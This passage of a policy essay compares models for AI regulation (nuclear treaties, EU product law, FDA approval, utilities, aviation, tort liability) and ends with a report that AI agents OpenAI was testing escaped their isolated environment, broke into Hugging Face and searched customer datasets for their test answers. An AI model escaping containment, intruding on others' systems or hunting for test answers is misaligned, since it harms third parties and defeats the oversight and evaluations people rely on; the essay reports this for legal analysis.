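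In a 2024 study, Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND compared nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering as possible models for governing AI. Vermeer concluded that the best model depends on facts about AI that people still dispute, such as how much harm it could do and how much physical equipment it requires.

Encryption is probably the most useful comparison to add to nuclear weapons. The American government long treated strong encryption as a weapon and restricted its export. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program, PGP, which soon spread abroad over the internet. Supporters later printed its code in a book, because the rules allowed people to export books. The government had given up most of the controls by 2000. An AI model's trained weights are much like PGP, since both are information that people can copy and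 send anywhere.

Genetic engineering is a more hopeful case. In 1974 leading biologists called for a pause in some experiments, and the following year they met at Asilomar in California to agree on precautions. The American government then made following these precautions a condition of its research grants. That worked because most of the scientists depended on such grants, whereas the companies that build the largest AI models raise their money from investors. The internet's engineers agreed on technical standards with little help from governments, but everyone gains when computers can communicate, whereas an AI developer who skips a safety test may gain an advantage over those who don't.

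The cases suggest that governments shouldn't look for one regulatory model for all of AI. Chips share some features with uranium, and model weights share some with encryption software. A proposal to regulate AI "like nuclear weapons" doesn't specify which part of AI the comparison covers.

### The proposals of 2026

Several people made such proposals in the autumn of 2026. In September Ivonne A-Baki, a diplomat then running to succeed Guterres, said governments should regulate AI in the same way as nuclear weapons. Her remarks in Lrytas' *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026) concern the need for the United States and China to cooperate and do not address how anyone would check that they were keeping an agreement. *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (Robinson and Üzümcü, 2026) cites both nuclear weapons and infectious diseases as global risks that countries have managed before. The Institute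 for Law & AI survey points out that naming an institution such as the IAEA as a model also brings in unstated assumptions about which of AI's problems need a global body and whether one is feasible.

Guterres now cites different precedents. On 24 November he told the Security Council that people trust "aviation, medicine, nuclear energy and beyond" because governments held the makers to account (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). He was referring to nuclear power, not nuclear weapons. The day before, in Barbados, he asked countries to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight and more openness about serious incidents and near misses (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026).

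The change matters because aviation regulators can usually assume that an airline doesn't want its planes to crash, while IAEA inspectors have to allow for a government that is deceiving them. Reporting near misses helps prevent accidents, but it won't catch a country that secretly trains a model it has promised not to train. In September Guterres had said that isolated and "unverifiable" pauses in AI development would not solve the problem, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). If he wants a pause that countries can verify, he will need something closer to IAEA safeguards than to aviation rules.

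On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, without naming any older regime, proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain will promote when it chairs the G20 in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office sets out the compact's four principles in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026): human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and using AI for good while keeping it from "bad actors". According to Byrne's transcript, Burnham told MPs that the independent experts might work inside the AI companies. They would then resemble the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants, and could make it somewhat easier to see what chips are doing. But keeping models from bad actors is a non-proliferation goal, and it will be hard to achieve for any model whose weights are already public.

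The person who runs the real IAEA is sceptical. In July Grossi said that he was no great supporter of "what some call AI governance", because nobody could put everything happening in Russia, China and the United States into one bag and pretend to manage it. The headline of RIA Novosti's *Гросси выступил против глобального контроля над искусственным интеллектом* (2026) has him opposing global control, but his own words were milder. He favoured some common criteria, and work with leading companies to secure minimum guarantees, as the IAEA works with Russia's state nuclear company. (Grossi was also running for Guterres's job, which may have made him careful about offending large countries.)

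The main obstacle is American opposition. President Trump told the General Assembly in September that the United States would have nothing to do with any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). In 1946 the United States, which then led in nuclear weapons, proposed international control itself, and the plan still failed. More than 20 countries, including Germany and Canada, have joined a Norwegian and Finnish initiative for international control of AI, as Teknisk Ukeblad's *Burnham* (2026) reports, but the companies with the most advanced models are mostly American and Chinese.

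*From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) describes a narrow deal on AI incidents between the two leading powers. The deal has a nuclear precedent that advocates of an IAEA for AI seldom mention. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other at once of any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon. They needed no inspectors or agreed limits on their arsenals for this, because neither wanted the other to mistake an accident for an attack. Two governments that fear losing control of their own AI systems, or being blamed for what those systems do abroad, have a similar reason to keep such a promise.

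## Product safety, medicines and utilities as models for domestic AI rules

A government can inspect and fine companies on its own territory without a rival's consent, so rules borrowed from older technologies are more likely to work at home than in a treaty. Lawmakers have borrowed heavily even in laws written specifically for AI. Goodman, an American law professor, observes that advocates have compared AI to consumer products, medicines and pollution as well as to nuclear weapons, and expects AI law to borrow from many precedents without committing to any of them. The European Union's AI Act, however, mainly follows one precedent, product safety law.

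### Hiring software with a CE mark

Under EU law, a toy manufacturer starts by identifying what the toy is for. The law states the safety requirements in general terms, and private standards bodies work out details such as how small a part may be. The manufacturer checks the toy against the standards, keeps a file of the evidence and attaches a CE mark, which lets it sell the toy anywhere in the EU. For some dangerous products, an independent body must do the checking before they go on sale. National authorities test goods already on sale. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) traces this system to 1985 and counts 29 laws within it, most of them product-specific.

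The European Commission followed the same steps when it proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) point out in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that much of the wording came from a 2008 decision on product safety. The draft sorted AI systems into four risk classes by "intended purpose", meaning the use the provider specifies. It banned a few purposes, such as some kinds of social scoring by governments, and imposed no requirements on most AI. It treated hiring as high-risk, so the provider of a program that ranks job applicants would have to assess the risks, use suitable data, keep records and let a person oversee the program. The provider would then check its own compliance and attach a CE mark. Only systems that identify people by their faces or other physical traits would need an outside assessor.

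Under the final Act, "product" in the EU's market surveillance regulation includes AI systems, as *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) explains. Congress used the same technique when it added cars to the whisky law.

It is much harder to write a standard for how often a hiring program may wrongly reject older applicants than for how hot a kettle's handle may get. *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) calls the EU AI Act's repeated references to fundamental rights unusual for a product law. It also objects that standards acquire something like the force of law although no parliament debates them and the EU's Official Journal does not print them in full. Defenders can reply that a provider may ignore the standards and prove compliance some other way, and that discrimination law still binds whoever does the hiring. But following the standards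 gives a provider a legal presumption of compliance, which few will want to give up.

### A product with no purpose

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius noticed early that a maker could avoid the bans in the draft EU AI Act by selling a system without a specific intended purpose. One ban covered systems that harm people by manipulating them subliminally. The Commission's example was an inaudible sound that kept lorry drivers at the wheel for too long. But the ban depended on the maker's intent, so a maker could sell a general-purpose system, let the buyer adapt it for manipulation, and deny having intended that use.

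After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, this became a problem for the whole Act, because a model that people use for many unrelated tasks has no intended purpose and therefore no risk class. If legislators instead counted every use customers might find, nearly every model would be high-risk.

The EU's institutions spent 2023 debating how to regulate general-purpose AI. National governments had proposed extending the high-risk duties to general-purpose systems that customers might put to high-risk uses, with the details to be settled later. The European Parliament wanted separate duties for the underlying models. In November, France, Germany and Italy argued for self-regulation through codes of conduct, partly out of concern for European start-ups such as France's Mistral.

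In December the negotiators agreed on a separate chapter for general-purpose models. Developers must document how they made a model, give that information to companies that build on it, follow a policy on copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Developers who publish a model's weights are exempt from some of these duties. If a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training compute exceeds a threshold, its developer must also test it for dangers, reduce them, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

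The negotiators therefore dropped the product analogy for the model but kept it for tools built on the model. A company that turns a general-purpose system into a hiring tool becomes that tool's provider and takes on the high-risk duties. This division seems sensible because the hiring tool, unlike the model, has a specific purpose. But the company may know little about how the model works and must rely on the developer's documentation.

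### Late standards

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through a law known as the Digital Omnibus, which delayed most of the high-risk rules. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems such as hiring software, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and to national governments being slow to set up the bodies that assess compliance.

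As a result, the chapter that negotiators improvised in 2023 has applied since August 2025, while most of the product-safety rules at the centre of the original draft still do not apply. The product-safety system works for toys and lifts because the necessary knowledge existed before the standards were written, as it did for the wire transfer rules that Sommer admired. For AI, the standards bodies had to develop much of that knowledge themselves.

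The Omnibus also made a provider's intentions matter more in some ways and less in others. AI that serves as a "safety component" of a product can be high-risk. Under the new definition, software has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce danger. Software that only improves performance or convenience does not count, unless its failure would endanger people.

For AI-generated nudes of real people, however, the EU's new ban does not require intent. It covers image generators made to produce such pictures, and also any generator for which they are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and whose provider has not taken reasonable precautions. For this kind of harm, the ban closes the gap that Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius found in 2021, and a provider can no longer defend itself by saying that it sells a general-purpose tool.

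### Approval before sale

A toy manufacturer can usually certify its own product, but a drug company needs a public authority's permission. In "An FDA for Algorithms" (2017), the American lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed a regulator for algorithms modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In 2023 the psychologist Gary Marcus suggested to a Senate committee that AI models go through a review like the FDA's.

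Before any person takes a new drug, the company sends the FDA its laboratory results, and the agency has 30 days to stop the first human trial. In phase 1, some 20 to 100 people take the drug so that researchers can find a safe dose. Phase 2 involves up to several hundred patients, and phase 3 usually 300 to 3,000, some of whom get a placebo or an existing treatment instead. The company must specify beforehand what it will measure (the endpoint), such as heart attacks within two years. If the drug works and its benefits outweigh its risks, the FDA approves it for a defined use. Doctors may prescribe it for other conditions, but the company generally may not advertise it for those uses.

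Parts of drug testing have an AI counterpart. Developers often release a model to a few testers first, which resembles the early phases of a drug trial, though a model that is good at hacking can harm people who never volunteered. The FDA has authorised more than a thousand AI medical devices, but a general-purpose model lacks the defined use of, say, a program that looks for tumours in scans. It may have an endpoint for a particular danger, such as whether it can break into a test network, but no endpoint shows whether it does more good than harm overall. Developers also keep changing their models, whereas a pill stays chemically the same after approval.

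Randomised trials, which drug regulators rely on, may transfer to AI better than people expect. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and the manufacturer withdrew it in 2004 after a trial of 2,586 people in which 46 of those taking it had heart attacks, strokes or similar events, against 26 of those on a placebo. No doctor could have seen this in individual patients, because many people have heart attacks anyway. AI companies could run such trials fairly cheaply, since online services already test new features on random groups of users, though mostly to measure how much people use the product. A comparison of teenagers with and without infinite scroll would have helped the jury in K.G.M.'s case.

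Critics object to the delay that drug-style approval would cause. The FDA aims to decide on a standard application about ten months after accepting it for review, and an AI developer may well have replaced its model by then. That is a good reason not to copy the whole procedure, but it doesn't rule out a short check for one specified danger. The US government tried to set up such a check in June 2026.

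### Thirty days' notice and a secret letter

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Mythos that was exceptionally good at hacking. President Trump responded on 2 June with an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It told agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities, and it let the director of the National Security Agency decide which models were "covered frontier models". Developers could volunteer to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. One clause states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence. In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) argues that the order had the right structure but should have been compulsory.

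The system no longer looked voluntary ten days later, when the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a confidential letter requiring a licence before any foreign national, anywhere, could use Mythos 5 or another new model, Fable 5. Anthropic withdrew both models from all its users and restored them on 1 July.

The department relied on export law, and therefore on an analogy. Under that law, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country. The typical case is handing over source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that people who type questions and read the answers have received any technology, since they never see the model's weights. The department had earlier treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. The department could reply that a rival can use a model's answers to train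 its own model, a technique called distillation. But a skilled programmer can also reconstruct source code from finished software, and the rules do not treat giving a foreigner finished software as this kind of export.

A judge who interpreted the rule by its purpose might be more sympathetic to the department. Export controls are meant to keep dangerous capabilities from adversaries, and someone can use Mythos to break into a network without having its weights. But the letter cited a rule about military intelligence in countries such as Russia and China, and also shut out Canadians and Norwegians, which is hard to justify on any reading of the rule.

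OpenAI evidently took notice, and on 26 June it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, as the government had requested. On 8 July the news site Axios reported that the government had cleared a broad launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, concludes that the framework is voluntary "in name only". Adam Conner, who wrote it, used the same description in the legal publication Lawfare in October. The government had still not published the framework by then, and Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models it covered.

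The system lacks most of the features that make drug approval tolerable. A drug company knows the standard in advance, applies before it has any customers, and can challenge a refusal in court. Anthropic got a secret letter after it had released the models. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called this the worst version of a licensing regime.

The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that any approval requirement will become a tool of political power, and prefers voluntary testing. The Center for American Progress offers a hypothetical example in which officials secretly give one party's national committee early access to a new model and deny it to the other party's. The danger is real, but the events of June show that it can arise without a licensing statute. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, blames broad executive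 discretion that bypasses ordinary rule-making and accountability.

Congress could limit an official's discretion to block an AI model. Film censorship law may be a better source of safeguards than medicine regulation, especially if courts decide that a model's output is speech. In 1965 the US Supreme Court let states license films only if the censor decided quickly, went to court to defend a refusal and bore the burden of proof. Congress could require the same of an official who blocks a model.

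### Railways, coal and cloud computing

Utility law addresses a different worry, the power of a company that other businesses can't do without. Sam Altman has said he foresees intelligence becoming "a utility like electricity or water". Sitaraman (2026) explains in *AI as a Public Utility* that American law once treated many more businesses as utilities, including grain elevators, banks and blacksmiths who shod horses. Lawmakers decided which businesses to include by analogy, looking for a family resemblance rather than applying a checklist. A typical utility sells a service that people need in order to do something else, in a market where competition works badly, perhaps because one network is cheaper than several or because customers can't easily switch.

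Sitaraman's two main questions are which layers of AI to regulate in this way and which tools suit each layer. Asad Ramzanali, who works with him at Vanderbilt University, divides AI into chips, cloud computing, models and applications. In *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology*, Ramzanali treats the cloud as the most pressing economic problem. Amazon, Microsoft and Google control roughly two-thirds of that market, and can favour some AI developers over others when they allocate computing power. He compares them to the railways, which once carried 90% of coal and whose prices the states and Congress regulated. He also recommends old tools, such as requiring cloud companies to treat similar customers alike and make their systems work with those of rivals. If that failed, the law could stop them from owning businesses that compete with their customers.

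The resemblance to utilities is good for cloud computing but weaker for AI models, because several companies sell models of similar quality and anyone can download others for free. Still, a business that has built its product around one model may suffer if it loses access. Vanderbilt Law School's *New VPA Report Recommends Net Neutrality for AI* gives the example of Windsurf, a coding tool that lost its access to Anthropic's Claude when Anthropic cut it off after reports that OpenAI might buy Windsurf. Ramzanali and a co-author, Rajan, would forbid model providers to discriminate unreasonably between "similarly situated" customers.

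This rule might not have helped Windsurf. OpenAI might have learned something useful from Claude's answers, whereas a railway did not teach a competitor how to build a railway by carrying its coal. The duty to serve everyone alike suited telegraphs partly because telegraph companies had less reason to fear their customers. A court would have to decide whether a company that a rival is about to buy is in the same situation as an independent one.

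One can reasonably favour borrowing regulatory tools from older industries while objecting to the extension of existing rules to new technology. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) complain in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that the US government governs new technology through laws written for other purposes and industries. Ramzanali would have Congress pass a new statute that uses a tool from railway law, whereas the Commerce Department extended an existing statute to cover something its text does not mention.

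### Aviation's two regimes

Opponents of utility regulation often point to the airlines. From 1938, the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which routes each American airline could fly and what it could charge. The Board admitted no new major airline in forty years. Congress began to end these controls in 1978, and inflation-adjusted fares fell. The safety rules for aircraft and pilots, which Congress had introduced in 1926 with the industry's support, stayed in place. Anyone who wants to regulate AI like aviation therefore needs to specify whether they mean the economic controls or the safety rules. The history is also a smaller problem for Ramzanali than it first appears, because the Board did most harm by keeping competitors out, which a duty to treat customers alike doesn't require.

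In *Lessons from the Past for Regulating AI* (2024), the regulatory scholar Susan Dudley compares American policy on flight, biotechnology and the internet, and asks whether AI needs an entirely new framework or whether existing authorities can deal with some of its risks. Flight got its own safety law. For biotechnology, the government decided in 1986 that existing agencies would regulate the products under existing laws, so the FDA handled the medicines and the Department of Agriculture handled many of the crops. For online commerce, the government declared in 1997 that the private sector should lead. The biotechnology approach is the easiest to apply to AI with a defined use. The EU has done something similar for aircraft. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, its aviation authorities keep their own procedures, and lawmakers need only take the AI Act's requirements into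 account when they write rules for AI safety components.

Incident reporting is the part of aviation law that AI policymakers most often want to copy. In December 1974, a TWA jet approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly avoided crashing. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach pilots at TWA. The government then set up a confidential reporting system under NASA, so that pilots would not have to report their mistakes to the agency that could punish them. NASA removes names from the reports before sharing the lessons, and a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation usually avoids a penalty.

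Voluntary reporting works in aviation because pilots know when they have nearly crashed, and their own lives are at risk. A person who gets bad medical advice from a chatbot may never find out, and a developer may not want its rivals or the public to hear about a failure. Voluntary reports would therefore miss many AI failures. Lawmakers could require companies to report failures and protect employees who speak up when their company doesn't, as California has now done.

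### What California took from tobacco

After vetoing SB 1047 in September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom asked three experts to advise the state. Their working group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) the following June. The report draws on the history of the internet, consumer products such as tobacco, and energy. Early decisions about the internet's design shaped what governments could do later. Tobacco companies denied in public that smoking caused cancer long after their own researchers had accepted it. Exxon's scientists predicted global warming fairly accurately from the late 1970s, while the company cast doubt on it.

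Bommasani and colleagues sum up their advice as "trust but verify". They want developers to publish information about their safety practices and tests, outsiders to check that information, whistleblowers to have protection, and a system for collecting reports of harm after release. They also want officials to be able to revise the thresholds that decide which companies the rules cover.

Like Belli's case for giving researchers access to data, this argument does not depend on a close resemblance between the products. However, the tobacco companies hid harms they knew about, whereas AI developers often don't know what their models can do and so can't disclose it. Outside testing and incident reports are therefore more important than publication, because they can reveal what nobody knew.

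The state's transparency law, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, follows the advice on publication most closely. Developers that build the largest models and have revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and, for each new model, a summary of their risk assessments. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law protects employees who warn of catastrophic dangers, and a state department must recommend every year whether to update its definitions of who is covered.

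The law requires much less verification. A large developer must disclose how far it used outside evaluators, but it doesn't have to use any, and the law doesn't give evaluators the legal protection that Bommasani and colleagues recommended. The incident rule is also much narrower than the aviation system. If a developer loses control of a model or someone gains unauthorized access to its weights, the event counts only if someone dies or is injured. Apart from a provision on models that deceive their own developers, the law requires few reports of near misses, so an AI company in United's position in 1974 would probably not have to tell anyone.

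## How quickly a mistaken comparison can be corrected

California's legislators expected to get parts of SB 53 wrong, so they required a state department to recommend changes to the law's definitions every year. Few statutes schedule such reviews, and court rulings don't. Dickinson worries most about bad statutes, because legislatures seldom revisit them. Supporters of AI-specific laws worry that courts will adopt a bad analogy and then follow it for decades. Both problems have occurred in American law.

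| Mistake | Made by | Correction | Corrected by | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Olmstead* (June 1928): a wiretap is not a search | Supreme Court | *Katz* (December 1967) | Supreme Court | 39 years |
| *Smith v. Maryland* (June 1979): callers can't expect to keep dialled numbers private | Supreme Court | *Carpenter* (June 2018), which limited the ruling but did not overrule it | Supreme Court | 39 years |
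| *Stratton Oakmont* (May 1995): a service that moderates posts is their publisher | New York trial court | Section 230 (February 1996) | Congress | under 9 months |
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (October 1986): a vague ban on exceeding "authorized access" | Congress | *Van Buren* (June 2021) | Supreme Court | nearly 35 years |
| Colorado AI Act (May 2024) | Colorado legislature | Senate Bill 26-189 (May 2026) | Colorado legislature | 2 years |

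In these cases, the speed of correction depended on who corrected the mistake rather than who made it. Legislatures took at most two years, whether the mistake was their own or a court's. The Supreme Court took more than thirty years to correct a mistake in a statute and longer to correct mistakes in its own precedents.

The table makes the two Fourth Amendment rulings look worse than they were, because Congress partly corrected each one within about seven years. In 1934 Congress forbade people to intercept and disclose telephone calls, and the Supreme Court applied the ban to federal agents three years later. In 1986 Congress required the police to get a court order before recording dialled numbers, though this order was much easier to get than a warrant.

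Five hand-picked cases can't show how long the average mistake lasts. All five are famous, and the table can include only mistakes that were eventually corrected. If Justice Thomas is right about *Zeran*, for example, courts have been misreading Section 230 since 1997. Other cases, such as *Fortnightly*, would also weaken the pattern. Congress took eight years to undo that ruling, longer than California's highest court took to cut back the eBay ruling. People also disagree about which rulings were mistakes, and Kerr defends *Smith*. The five cases are enough to refute the claims that courts soon correct themselves and that a bad statute always lasts, but not much more.

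### The Colorado AI Act

In May 2024, Colorado enacted the first comprehensive state law on AI discrimination, covering fields such as hiring and lending. It was due to take effect in February 2026, but the legislature later moved the date to 30 June, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler.

On 9 April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block Colorado's AI law. xAI used an analogy of its own, arguing that an AI model is a protected form of expression, as LexisNexis' *Trump Administration's Challenge to CO's AI Law & More* (2026) reports. The US Justice Department joined in on 24 April. It objected that the disclosure rules compelled companies to speak and that the rules against discrimination made them take account of race and sex, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor's enforcement blocked*. Colorado's attorney general then joined xAI and the Justice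 Department in asking for a pause. On 27 April a magistrate judge shielded companies from penalties until shortly after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction, as Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* describes.

Without waiting for that ruling, the Colorado General Assembly repealed the relevant part of the state's code and enacted a new version in *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which the governor signed on 14 May. The 2024 act will therefore never take effect, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) points out. The new law covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about people, and drops several of the old duties. It starts on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's suit delays it, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The privacy group EPIC complains that the law exempts many of the businesses likely to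 use such tools, and that only the attorney general can enforce it.

This is fast, but hard to call learning from experience. No applicant ever used the 2024 act and no company ever had to comply with it, so nobody found out whether it would have reduced discrimination or driven businesses away. Its opponents were a rich company and the federal government. Bad statutes that burden someone powerful should be less likely to survive than Dickinson fears, but powerful opponents can remove a good statute just as quickly.

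### Making rules from one dispute

Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that great cases, like hard cases, make bad law. In "Do Cases Make Bad Law?" (2006), Frederick Schauer suspects that ordinary cases may do so too. A judge who makes a rule while deciding a dispute can easily assume that the facts of that dispute are typical of everything the rule will cover. They may not be, partly because the people who go to court are an unrepresentative sample of the people the rule affects. In *Smith*, the justices made a rule that covered everyone with a telephone while considering the case of a robber who had made threatening calls to his victim.

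*Do Cases Generate Bad AI Law?* (Solow-Niederman, 2024) applies Schauer's argument to fourteen private lawsuits over generative AI that were pending in American courts in October 2023. The essay treats these lawsuits as a form of regulation that has already begun, because they determine which injuries count and who can get redress. Regulating through lawsuits has advantages, since they bring problems to legislators' attention, can force companies to reveal how their systems work, and may be the only option while Congress is deadlocked.

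The plaintiffs, however, were mostly people with something valuable to protect, such as established authors and artists. Many of the cases were so alike that courts in northern California and New York grouped them before a few judges. Privacy claims did worse, because courts tend to dismiss them unless the plaintiff can show a concrete injury. For this reason, a judge threw out the privacy claims of programmers who sued the coding platform GitHub. Law made in this way will cover novelists' books in much more detail than other people's forum posts, and Anthropic's settlement over pirated books fits that prediction.

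Solow-Niederman suggests that more litigation may correct mistaken comparisons. A judge who has seen many different disputes has less reason to treat the first one as typical. But more lawsuits improve the law only if some of them end in a ruling that a higher court can review, and the Garcia and Anthropic cases both ended in settlements.

Legislators also generalise from single examples, as Nevada's did from Google's car. In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (2026), the law professor Kate Klonick warns that self-serving hype about one AI break-in is steering regulators towards the wrong fixes. A legislature can at least hear from people who aren't in the dispute, though it may ignore them.

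### Why mistakes last

Precedent is one reason courts are slow to correct a mistaken comparison. Even the Supreme Court overrules itself reluctantly, especially when the earlier ruling interpreted a statute, because it reasons that Congress can amend the statute if it disagrees. When Congress is deadlocked, the mistake goes uncorrected.

Correction can also be slow because businesses come to depend on a rule. In 1967 the Supreme Court held that a state could not make a mail-order company collect its sales tax unless the company had a physical presence there, such as a shop. By 1992 the Court doubted that it would reach the same result if the question were new, but it kept the rule, partly because an industry had come to depend on it. The rule then applied to online shops too. The Court overruled it in *South Dakota v. Wayfair* (2018), when the states were losing an estimated $8 billion to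 $33 billion a year. Four justices dissented, although they agreed that the 1967 ruling was wrong. Chief Justice Roberts wrote for them that online commerce had grown up under the rule and that Congress should decide whether to change it.

AI companies may benefit from the same reasoning. An article in Lawfare predicts that the Supreme Court will avoid the AI copyright cases unless a lower court threatens the industry's finances or the appeals courts disagree on something important. By the time it took a case, the companies would have spent years building on whatever the lower courts allowed.

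How quickly a mistake is corrected also depends on whom it hurts. Crootof and Ard contrast a permissive approach, which allows a technology until someone shows that it does harm, with a precautionary one, which restricts it until someone shows that it is safe enough. If a permissive rule turns out to be wrong, the people whom the technology harms have to campaign to change it, and they may be scattered and may each lose only a little. The companies that hope to profit have to campaign against a mistaken precautionary rule, and they are few, rich and easy to organise. So a rule that is too strict tends to attract capable opponents, while one that is too lenient can last for a long time. Colorado's act and Section 230 both fit this account.

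Regulatory mistakes are not always corrected quickly. The Civil Aeronautics Board kept new airlines out for forty years because the existing airlines were content with the arrangement and the passengers who paid too much were not organised. A licensing system for AI could survive in the same way if the largest developers came to like it. Crootof and Ard don't claim that either approach is always better. They want lawmakers to choose one deliberately and consider who will be able to correct it.

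### When the damage exceeds the company's assets

Correcting a rule does not undo harm that has already happened. Courts usually deal with that harm by making the wrongdoer pay for it, and the threat of having to pay is supposed to prevent the next accident. Compensation and deterrence both depend on the wrongdoer having enough money to pay.

Suppose an AI company has assets of $10 billion and a 1% chance each year of causing an accident that costs other people $200 billion. On average it causes $2 billion of harm a year. A better system for containing its models would cost $300 million a year and halve the risk, which would prevent $1 billion of expected harm a year. The system is plainly worth buying. But the company can't lose more than it owns, so if it is strictly liable, halving the risk saves it only:

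0.5% × $10 billion = $50 million a year

If the company considers only money, it won't buy the system, because the purchase would pay for itself only if the company had at least $60 billion to lose. Raising the damages to $400 billion makes no difference, because the court can still collect only $10 billion.

Strict liability, which Solove's comparison with tigers supports, gives the company slightly less incentive to buy the system than negligence law does. Under negligence law, a company that bought the system would have taken reasonable care and would owe nothing for any accident that still happened. The purchase would then save it 1% of $10 billion, or $100 million. That is twice the saving under strict liability, but still too little to justify the purchase.

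Real companies also care about their reputations, and some AI developers are worth far more than $10 billion. But the owner of the Fukushima nuclear plant could not pay for the 2011 accident, which cost over 20 trillion yen (well over $100 billion). Japanese law made the company liable without limit and without proof of fault, but the government financed the compensation and took control of the company.

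In 1984 the economist Steven Shavell listed the considerations for choosing between holding companies liable after harm and setting safety rules beforehand. Liability works well when companies understand their risks better than officials do, and it saves the cost of regulating people who never hurt anyone. It works badly when the harm exceeds what a company can pay, or when nobody is likely to sue. AI developers understand their models better than officials do, but the damage from the most serious feared accidents would exceed what most developers could pay. This suggests using liability for ordinary AI accidents and adding safety rules for the largest ones.

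Compulsory insurance is an obvious remedy, since an insurer with its own money at risk would charge a careless company more. If the company in the example had to carry $40 billion of cover, it would have $50 billion at stake in all. Halving the risk would then save it $250 million a year in premiums and expected losses, rather than $50 million, but that is still less than the system costs. The remedy also assumes that someone will sell the cover. In the stock market filing that Solove quotes, Anthropic calls the market for insuring AI risks "nascent" and says it may be unable to get some kinds of cover at a reasonable price, or at all.

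The law professor Gabriel Weil, in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (2026), still thinks that liability can be the main way to control AI risks if legislators or courts change the law. Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026) summarises his plan as strict liability, compulsory insurance with coverage that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities, and punitive damages for risks that nobody can insure.

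The punitive damages are meant to charge a company for the risk of a disaster while it can still pay. In the example, $150 billion of the possible damage is not covered. At a 1% annual risk, that is an expected loss of $1.5 billion a year. If the same carelessness also causes a small accident about once every four years, a court could add $6 billion to the damages for each one. The company would then pay an average of $1.5 billion a year, which it could afford.

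This plan is ingenious, but a court would have to estimate the probability of something that has never happened, and that estimate would determine nearly the whole award. The Supreme Court also said in 2003 that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation will seldom be constitutional. If an accident did $5 million of harm, punitive damages would normally have to be less than $50 million. The plan also depends on the victims of small accidents suing.

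### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability got out of their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to California's account in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The agents reached five customer datasets, and Hugging Face concluded that they were looking for the answers to their test. The incident did little damage but had large implications, so it was close to the kind of accident that Weil's plan needs.

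But the victim, Hugging Face, did not sue. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he wanted some way to hold companies accountable for such mistakes, but that the company would take no legal action for the time being (Asharq Al-Awsat, *When Rogue AI Launches a Cyberattack, Who Is Legally Responsible?*, 2026). By September he was arguing that existing computer crime laws were probably sufficient (Bolt, *Even After an AI Cyberattack*, 2026), but his argument is less persuasive because nobody had used them.

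The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is the obvious law to apply to the attack by OpenAI's agents. It may be too narrow for this case, although people criticised it for decades as too broad. Prosecutors have to show that a defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised, and nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack anyone. The law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that the reports on the incident would read like a confession if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes both Ohm and a former Justice Department official who would not bring a charge under the act as it stands.

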